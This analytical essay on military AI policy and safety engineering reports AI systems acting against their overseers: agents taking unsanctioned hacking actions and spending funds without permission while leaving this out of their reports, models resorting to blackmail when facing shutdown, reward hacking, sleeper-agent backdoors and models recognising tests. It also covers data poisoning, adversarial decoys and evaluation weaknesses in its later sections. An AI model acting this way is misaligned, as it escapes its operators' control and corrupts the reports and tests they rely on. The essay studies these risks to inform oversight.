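It is unclear how far the government has carried out any of these provisions. The deadlines for the team and the committee have passed, but that doesn't mean either body exists or has done useful work.

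Congress had apparently not settled the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill by early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon still planned to work with Congress that month on legal authorities for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, though support for the command in the bill looked doubtful. The bill's provisions on AI are not binding unless it becomes law.

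### The office in charge of responsible AI

For AI that is not part of a weapon, much depends on the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. Its main documents are a 2021 memo with six tenets and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examines the programme's progress in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026.

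The chief digital and AI officer writes the guidance and oversees the programme, which the military services and agencies are supposed to carry out. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that officer down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defence.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

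The working council, where different parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during the gap. The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it must meet, and Military Times quotes the auditors' warning that it could stop meeting again.

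The auditors also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, gives these results:

- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
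- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Ten projects out of 378 are too few to establish how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. A careful team should identify risks, so the six are not necessarily a bad sign. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because a model can become less accurate as the enemy changes its vehicles or tactics. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to monitor autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for changes that call for new tests. For AI that is not part of a weapon, the responsible-AI memo only encourages monitoring.

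KJZZ quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that its staff should follow them.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing needs. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The auditors have waited longer for action on earlier recommendations about who handles AI collaboration and who identifies the AI workforce. Those recommendations remain open, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says the auditors asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on them.

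### Allied and international rules

Britain's approach covers more kinds of system. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI from November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only advises. It makes named senior officers responsible for putting the ministry's ethical principles into practice. One of those principles is that people who work with an AI system should understand it well enough for their role, which justified trust requires in part. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff as internal policy, but it isn't an act of Parliament.

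NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's principles and also apply to AI in general. Because they are political commitments, member states have to turn them into national rules before the principles constrain a particular unit.

The wider international texts are even weaker. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, but its resolutions do not bind states. Separate UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so any treaty they produce could leave out decision support, as Directive 3000.09 does. At the third REAIM summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, but the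 United States and China did not.

The law of armed conflict binds armed forces whatever software they use. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. A commander therefore can't escape the duty by pointing to an AI system's confidence score. But the law doesn't specify how accurate that score has to be, or how long an analyst should spend checking it.

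### What binds, and what it tests

| Rule | Whom it binds | Engineered risk | Operator trust | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, for weapons | Realistic tests, monitoring, ways to shut down | Clear displays, trained operators | Room for "appropriate" judgement |
| Memorandum 11 | US national security agencies | Testing, with no pass mark | Training in AI's limits | No test |
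| Section 1533 | The Pentagon, by statute | Common assessment of models | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| Responsible-AI tenets | Nobody strictly; the Pentagon expects compliance | Verification and monitoring | Education and training | No comparison of decisions |
| JSP 936 | British defence staff | Safety and reliability throughout use | Users must understand the system | Human responsibility |
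| NATO principles | Members, politically | Reliability and the ability to switch off | Explainability | Human responsibility |

The rules cover engineered risk best, especially for weapons. For operator trust, they mostly require training and clear displays. These are useful, but an operator can complete the training and still accept an AI system's wrong answers as readily as its right ones. None of these rules clearly requires a trial to check whether operators do this.

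Directive 3000.09 goes furthest on human judgement. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, they must verify that its controls and training have been shown to *allow* appropriate judgement. But a commander who is free to use judgement can still decide worse with the machine than without it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, though GAO notes that it also calls for metrics of AI's effect on the mission. These could include a comparison of staffs working with and without a system, but only if someone chooses to run one.

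## How far can known failures be engineered down?

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. Safety engineers have a long-established method for working towards one. They list the ways a system could cause harm, rate how bad and how likely each one is, define the conditions in which the system may run, add safeguards, test, and then argue in writing that the remaining risk is low enough for the job. The method handles much of what can go wrong in an AI system, but it works less well when errors depend on an enemy's choices.

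### Listing and rating the hazards

The US military's standard for this work, MIL-STD-882E (2012), separates a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm itself. If the launcher-recognition program mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher, that is a hazard, and the harm would be a strike that kills the driver.

Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from catastrophic, which includes any death, through critical and marginal to negligible. Probability runs from frequent through probable, occasional and remote to improbable, with a separate level for eliminated hazards. A table combines the two ratings into high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic hazard counts as medium risk even when it is improbable, so the developers of a targeting tool can't reduce the risk to low just by making wrong strikes rarer.

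The probability rating depends heavily on whether engineers count errors per site or over the system's life. Suppose the program goes badly wrong on one site in 10,000. That sounds remote for a single site, but at the 1,000 recommendations an hour that Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven, it would mean one bad error every ten hours, or about 72 in a month of continuous use. The standard defines its levels over the life of an item, so this hazard would rate as frequent.

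The standard also says that engineers can't work out the failure probability of software from past records, as they might for a pump. It tells them to consider how much control the software has and requires more analysis and testing as that control increases. Software that only informs an operator's decision gets less scrutiny than software that acts by itself, even where the possible harm is death. Less scrutiny is sensible for a pressure reading if the operator has other gauges. It is a poor fit for a ranked target list, because the reader has no other way to see the sites the program left out.

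Engineers can only rate the hazards they think of. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a routine for finding more of them. Analysts draw the steps that the person and the machine each take, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point they ask the same questions:

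- How often is the output acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Does the system report how uncertain it is?
- Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for?

The analysts then trace the causes and effects of each failure. Larwood and colleagues apply this to an imaginary AI tool that suggests where an air traffic controller should fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One possible failure is a suggestion that the controller can't understand in time. This might happen because traffic is near the edge of the operating envelope, or because the tool keeps reordering the queue in response to tiny changes in its data. The controller might then start ignoring the tool or following its suggestions without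 understanding them.

A target list could fail in a similar way if a site jumped from 25th place to third because one vehicle's score just crossed a threshold. Engineers could steady the list by having the program move the site up only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several images.

### An envelope that staff can check

In February 1991 a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) attributes the miss to an error in the battery's timing software. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer stored one tenth slightly inaccurately. This did no harm over a few hours, but after about 100 hours of continuous running the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked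 for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

Engineers had designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, so the battery was operating outside those limits. Restarting it would have reset the clock. According to congressional auditors, the Army had warned crews that very long running times could cause this problem, but had not said how long was too long. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have given the crew a specific rule to follow.

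Limits are harder to write for programs that learn from examples. ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, reports that Maven's image recognition first learned from Middle Eastern data, mostly from Afghanistan. When staff tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine in 2022, it wasn't useful, and its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Although a crew can check how many hours a computer has been running, they can't easily check whether a snowy field differs from the training images in a way that affects the program's results.

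Larwood and colleagues suggest a built-in warning when the system nears the edge of its envelope, though they admit that the edge may be hard to detect. They also suggest designing the system for a wider range of conditions than commanders expect to meet, as a safety margin. They describe validating an envelope as an open research question.

### Safeguards against known failures

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards in order of preference. The best option is to remove the hazard by design. If that is impossible, engineers should change the design to make the hazard less likely or less severe, then add protective features, then add warnings. Procedures and training come last. The usual defence of decision support is that a human reviews the target list, but that review is a procedure, so it falls in the standard's least preferred category.

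An enemy who can reach a model's training data can corrupt the model before anyone fields it. ARI gives the example of poisoned images that cause a model to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. The operator would see no sign of a fault, because the model is working as it was trained to. Testing it on images from the same poisoned collection might not reveal the problem either. Developers can record where every image came from and test the model on images that a separate team gathered, but ARI considers it unclear whether current checks of this kind are good enough for high-risk military uses. Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, which is even harder to find by testing.

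Enemies can also deceive a sound model while it is in use. In one demonstration that ARI describes, researchers stuck tape on a stop sign in a particular pattern, and an image-recognition system confidently classified it as a speed limit sign. Combining different sensors helps, because tape that fools a camera does not change a vehicle's heat or its radar reflection. But an enemy with more money could build a heated metal decoy that fools cameras, heat sensors and radar.

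Flattering the user is a subtler failure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Engineers could test for this by asking for the same estimate twice, once neutrally and once after a message saying that the commander wants to approve the strike. A drop from 12 civilian deaths in the neutral version to seven in the other, for example, would show that the message had changed the answer.

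A design change would work better here than telling operators to watch for flattery. Engineers could move the calculation from the language model to a fixed program that uses only data on the weapon, the buildings and the population, so that the user's wording could not change the number. The model might still flatter the user through the strike options it shows, so engineers would have to test for that separately.

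Neither ARI nor Rosen and Anderson-Samways give rates for poisoning or flattery in military systems. A careful trial could measure the rate of flattery. Past records would be a poor guide to the probability of poisoning, which depends on whether a particular enemy can tamper with the data and wants to.

### How often do language models make things up?

Researchers have measured fabricated facts, or hallucinations, much more often. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a War on the Rocks commentary, puts the hallucination rate of frontier models at about 27 to 85 percent when they answer brief questions of fact, and as high as 94 percent when the question is about something that doesn't exist. The figures come from *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests that researchers ran on 13 models.

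The figures match the paper, but they do not describe today's frontier models. The most capable commercial model tested was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 85 percent figure is for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The 94 percent figure is for Mistral-7B, another small model, on questions about animals, plants, bacteria and medicines whose names the researchers made up by mixing parts of real ones. The best model on those questions gave invented information only 11 percent of the time.

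The 27 percent is also easy to misread, because it covers only the questions that the model tried to answer. That model, Llama-3.1-405B, refused 57 percent of the questions. Over the whole set, it was right about 32 percent of the time and wrong about 12 percent of the time. GPT-4o refused only 4 percent and was right on 53 percent, but it was wrong on 43 percent. If a model refuses a question about how much fuel an enemy brigade has, the analyst can go back to the files, but a false answer may end up in the plan.

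Newer models still make many errors on hard questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models questions on law, medicine, research and coding, with two follow-ups each. Except on the coding questions, they checked whether the source a model cited supported each claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60 percent without web search and 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2's rate in its reasoning mode fell from 54 percent to 38 percent with search. They chose hard and often obscure questions, and AI companies have since released newer models, so these rates are not forecasts for a military system.

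The kind of error the models made may matter more to an intelligence staff than the error rate. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search got the reference wrong for only 6 percent of claims, but for 52 percent the source did not support the content. A reviewer who only confirmed that each cited report existed would miss most of these errors. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

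Results vary just as much with the task. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. The best model, GPT-5, made factual errors in 25 percent of cases but strayed from the input it was given in under 1 percent. The second figure is encouraging for tools that summarise supplied documents, although answering short questions is a weak test of summarising a day's intelligence reports. The model that gives the most correct answers is also not necessarily the one that hallucinates least. In a test by Artificial Analysis (2025), Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 percent.

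*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. The rates ran from 3.6 to 5.0 percent of all packages mentioned, and the best model was no better than the best one from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned. It also had the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as the best of the five.

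| Test | Task | Lowest rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluLens* | Short questions drawn from Wikipedia | 27% | Wrong answers among questions attempted |
| Fan and colleagues | Hard questions with follow-ups | 30% | Unsupported claims, or faulty responses in coding |
| *HalluScore* | Arabic questions that provoke errors | 25% | Factual errors |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Writing code | 3.6% | Invented packages among those mentioned |

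Engineers doing a military hazard analysis would have to take their own measurements instead of using any of these numbers. They would need to test the chosen model on the kind of documents the staff works with, and count refusals separately from false answers.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose testers are worried about one very serious failure, such as labelling a marked hospital as a military site. They run *n* trials and it never happens. If its true probability is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

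(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is very close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. To support a claim that the failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If the failure occurs once in those 30,000, the bound rises to about one in 6,300, and testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to one in 10,000.

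Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of test cases, and think the effort is worthwhile given what a failure in combat could do. Computers can run 30,000 images quickly, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each one, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes an image. If the force wants the same assurance for desert, forest and towns, each by day and by night, it needs six sets of trials, or 180,000 images.

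The bound also holds only if the trials are representative and independent. Video frames from the same drone flight are not independent, because they share the same light, weather and ground. If each flight effectively counts as one trial, 30,000 frames from 30 flights give a bound of about 10 percent.

Changing the software can make test results obsolete. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which forces buy hardware over decades but update AI models within hours. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for requiring the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. They argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. Running 30,000 trials in 30 days would mean 1,000 a day and leave no time to fix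 any problems found.

### Why a good detector can usually be wrong

A detector can have impressive test results and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector that flags 95 percent of launchers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else (its false-positive rate) would raise, on average, 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

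| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any given object, but other objects outnumber launchers 99 to 1, so the small share it wrongly flags is larger than the number of launchers it correctly flags.

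The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common launchers are. If a supplier tests the same detector on images of which half show launchers, about 98 percent of its flags will be right. If the area contains only ten launchers, fewer than one in 20 will be. So a buyer who knows the sensitivity and the false-positive rate can't tell how likely a flag is to be right without estimating how many launchers the enemy has there.

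A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose a different sensor, with the same error rates, looks at all 293 flagged objects, and the staff keep only those it also flags. About 90 launchers and four other objects remain, so about 96 percent of the surviving flags are right. The staff now miss ten launchers instead of five, which might be acceptable for a strike list but not for warning troops about an ambush. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. The second check helps much less if both sensors tend to flag the same harmless objects, such as a lorry carrying a long pipe.

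### What an enemy does to the figures

Both calculations assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. But an enemy, unlike fog, will look for whatever the detector handles badly and do more of it.

Suppose the enemy in the last example puts out 200 decoys, which the detector flags as readily as uncovered launchers, and hides the real launchers under netting, so that the detector finds only half of them. The detector now flags 50 launchers, 190 decoys and the same 198 other objects. Only about one flag in nine is right, although the software has not changed.

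An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose a program fails on one vehicle in 20,000 because of an unusual pattern of stripes. An enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every launcher, and the program may then miss nearly all of them. The test result was accurate for the vehicles tested, but the enemy has made them unrepresentative. The pattern would also work against every headquarters that runs the same program, so the failures would no longer be independent. Human analysts also make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same one for the same reason.

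ARI quotes a warning that a system whose behaviour an enemy can predict is open to "behavioral hacking". Before fielding a system, forces can hire specialists to attack it as an enemy would. If three specialists take two weeks to find a pattern that hides a launcher, commanders learn roughly how hard the system is to fool, but they do not get a failure rate to put in the hazard table.

Sofia and colleagues work at a German research institute that wants to adapt civilian engineering methods for defence. They believe much of the necessary technology already works in cars, factories and power grids, but engineers still have to validate it against enemies who jam signals and cut connections. They schedule adversarial testing for 2026 and 2027, and validation under realistic operational conditions for 2029 and 2030.

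### When stopping is not safe

A self-driving car that loses a sensor can usually slow down and pull over. Many civilian machines have a safe state like this, so engineers can handle a failure by stopping them. Where stopping would be harmful, engineers aim for graceful degradation, in which performance falls in steps and the system remains useful at each one. Sofia and colleagues argue that software can make this possible by monitoring itself as it runs.

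If the launcher program lost its radar data, it could continue with cameras alone, showing fewer sites and marking each as less certain. If it lost its communications, it could keep the last list on screen, clearly marked with its age. If the program failed altogether, analysts could work through the raw images in an order agreed beforehand. This works only if the force still has enough analysts and they have practised.

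In combat, doing nothing can be as deadly as doing the wrong thing. A Patriot battery that shut itself down whenever its clock looked wrong would not have protected the soldiers at Dhahran. A hazard list for air defence therefore needs to include both missing a real missile and shooting at a friendly aircraft, and a safeguard against one may make the other more likely.

The Patriot's later history shows that hasty safeguards can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. ARI reports that the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to act. After that shootdown, the Army ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare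 them, but in that status the system fired automatically and shot down the F/A-18. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure.

The standby rule was a procedure, the kind of safeguard engineers prefer least, and it depended on the crew remembering what each status did. The routine Larwood and colleagues propose might have exposed the problem, because the order to change status is a point where a person passes something to the machine. Engineers could then have made "ready" and "free to fire" two separate settings.

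### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

After testing, engineers write a safety case, a document that explains why they think the system is safe enough to use. They break its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For the launcher program, the main claim might be that using it to choose where drones look again will cause no more wrongful strikes than the current method.

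| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the program only inside its envelope | Logs of region, season and sensor | A move to a new region |
| It flags few civilian vehicles | Trials on images that a separate team gathered | A software update, or new enemy decoys |
| Drone crews catch most false flags | Exercises with planted errors | Less time for each site |
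| Staff can work without it | Timed drills with the program off | Fewer analysts, or lapsed practice |

The right-hand column matters most in war, because it lists what staff should watch for. If a patrol finds a new type of decoy, the claim about civilian vehicles no longer has good support, and commanders should restrict the program until testers have tried it on the decoy. Browne and Bailey similarly point out that a system that was ready when a force fielded it may no longer be ready after retraining.

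The people who write a safety case usually want to field the system, so they may stop looking for hazards too early. ARI wants Congress to require suppliers to document known failures, training data and suitable uses before the government awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed by the time it is in the field.

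## What protects against failures nobody foresaw?

A supplier can document only the failures it knows about. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump might break because they know what each part does. A neural network has no such parts to examine, as CNAS explains, because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers that training adjusts together.

There are also too many situations to list. Twenty features that a scene may or may not have, such as snow, smoke or a collapsed bridge, combine in more than a million ways. Engineers might write down the hazards for a few hundred of these combinations, but they have no written rules for reasoning about the rest.

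AI agents make the list even longer, since an agent with ten tools can use them in ten billion different ten-step sequences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, warns that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated and turn a minor error into a major one. In one of its examples, an agent meant to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. A hazard list that covered only crashes and disobeyed orders would have missed this failure.

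### Errors that point the same way

A CNAS working paper from March 2026 argues that misalignment is a different problem from unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, because it has the right objective but pursues it badly. A misaligned system may be good at pursuing the wrong objective. If a targeting program has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will find more of them. The program may also pass its tests, because the wrong objective can produce correct answers until conditions change.

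The errors also add up. Suppose a program estimates fuel for 100 convoys and is off by 50 litres each time. If the estimates are too high as often as too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 500 litres. But if training rewarded the program for economical plans and every estimate is 50 litres too low, the force is 5,000 litres short.

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces unfamiliar situations, and enemies try to produce more of them. Developers also train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need secrecy, deception and force when these are authorised. Teaching a model to deceive an enemy but never its own staff is harder than teaching it never to deceive anyone.

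The argument is weakest where it claims that the problem grows with capability. CNAS itself reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to cheating on tasks, and that both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. Greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model more misaligned, though it does increase the harm a misaligned model could do.

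### How a model learns the wrong objective

In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. CNAS describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and gave it feedback on how well it grasped objects. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A model that drafts intelligence assessments could similarly learn to produce whatever looks rigorous to the reviewers who score it.

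An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". A launcher detector could fail in the same way if every launcher in its training images stood beside trees, because it might have learned to find vehicles beside trees. Test images from the same collection would not expose the error.

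Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave harmfully only when their input contained a specific trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The experiment shows that a buyer can't rule out a hidden trigger by testing the finished model, though it doesn't show that triggers arise by themselves, because the researchers planted these deliberately.

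Fixing a known failure can also create an unforeseen one. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company's report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, suggests that the behaviour may have come from training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

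### Were the worst results contrived?

Critics have called the scenarios in the best-known misalignment experiment unrealistic. In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers let leading models read and send email in a simulated company. In one scenario, a model learned that it faced being shut down and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. CNAS reports that the researchers conceded that a real deployment would be unlikely to combine so many cues for bad behaviour. Models had also behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use.

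CNAS replies that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. This is fair, but such a failure shows only that the behaviour is possible. Evidence of milder failures under realistic conditions is more useful to a military buyer. OpenAI found that in conversations resembling real use, GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted the claim.

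Agents then exceeded their authority on live systems in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its misuse filters. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute and another outside tester disclosed cases on the same day, and that some of the attempts they described succeeded.

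Ten of 122 runs is about 8 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how often ordinary products fail. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that the testers allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do.

In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI attributes the break-in to misaligned behaviour and concedes that earlier warning signs could have led to a faster response. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

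A smaller case may be more relevant to a military staff. In June an OpenAI research model was missing something it needed for a task on a test network. It used funds from an account it had no permission to use, and left this out of its final report. The funds had no real value. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, OpenAI concluded that a model may decide an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent. A planning agent would make the same kind of error if it decided a restricted zone was out of date, routed a drone through it and reported only that the mission had succeeded.

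In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described balancing that ability with staying in scope as difficult (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). Commanders will want both qualities, since an agent that gives up whenever it loses communications is of little use and one that ignores the limits of its orders is dangerous.

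These incidents weaken the objection about contrived scenarios, because nobody had set out to tempt the agents into misbehaving. But most of the incidents happened in cyber tests, where the task was to get past defences. They are good evidence about agents with tools and network access, but much weaker evidence about a model that summarises reports.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some safety groups have used speculative dangers and talk of an arms race to replace established safety thresholds with vaguer ones. They want military AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to safety-critical systems. They also reject average human performance as a benchmark, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. On this view, a force need not settle whether a model is misaligned, because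 it should not use any model unless someone can show that the risk is below the threshold. This rule is clear, but it would leave some decisions with people whose error rate may be higher than the model's. A force also can't satisfy the rule by counting failures, because some may not have appeared yet.

### What a passed test is worth

Tests are less reliable when a model can recognise them. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time on some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When the company suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS adds that the reward-based training behind much recent progress appears to increase awareness sharply, so newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

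Imagine 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are bad, meaning they would exceed their authority if they had the chance. A test catches 80 of the 100 and never fails a good model. Of the 920 that pass, 20 are bad, or about 2 percent. But suppose the bad models recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 16 of them, so 984 models pass and 84 of those are bad. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is bad only from 10 percent to about 8.5 percent.

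The example assumes that a model always behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Anthropic's figures do not show. Still, repeating the test thousands of times would not help much, because the upper bound on the failure rate that statisticians calculate from trials without failures holds only if the system behaves the same way in use.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one when the model may know it is being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cyber scenarios with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. It carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs the model acknowledged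 in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, but took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the behaviour. Even if the model took more liberties because nothing real was at stake, it still disobeyed its instructions, and a military user would want to know that.

Evaluators can partly get around this by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. CNAS warns that if the government rejects any model whose reasoning mentions deception, developers may train their models to stop mentioning it without training them to stop deceiving.

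### Narrow access and isolation

Some protections work without anyone predicting the failure. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that staying in control requires enough capacity to absorb whatever gets in the way, including enough time to react. A headquarters with spare analysts, paper maps and an hour to react can survive many kinds of software failure that nobody there predicted.

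Limiting an agent's access protects against unforeseen failures, because an agent can't delete a file it can't reach, whatever made it try. But it also reduces the capacity the agent needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the Pentagon's US National Security Agency (NSA), advised organisations never to give agents broad access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A month later, Memorandum 11 told agencies to make frontier models broadly available without delay, and Army Cyber Command is building agents to attack networks. It is difficult to see how a force could build such agents and follow the advice, which isn't binding.

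AI systems tend to gain access to more data and tools over time. CNAS expects pressure to widen access as models improve, because a better model can do more with more data. The guidance describes an imaginary purchasing agent whose owners give it broad permissions and check them only at the start. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool the agent uses then gains all of the agent's permissions, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action.

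Isolation puts a barrier around an AI system so that an agent that misbehaves can't reach anything outside. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted network connections and tells operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. That advice looks sound after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

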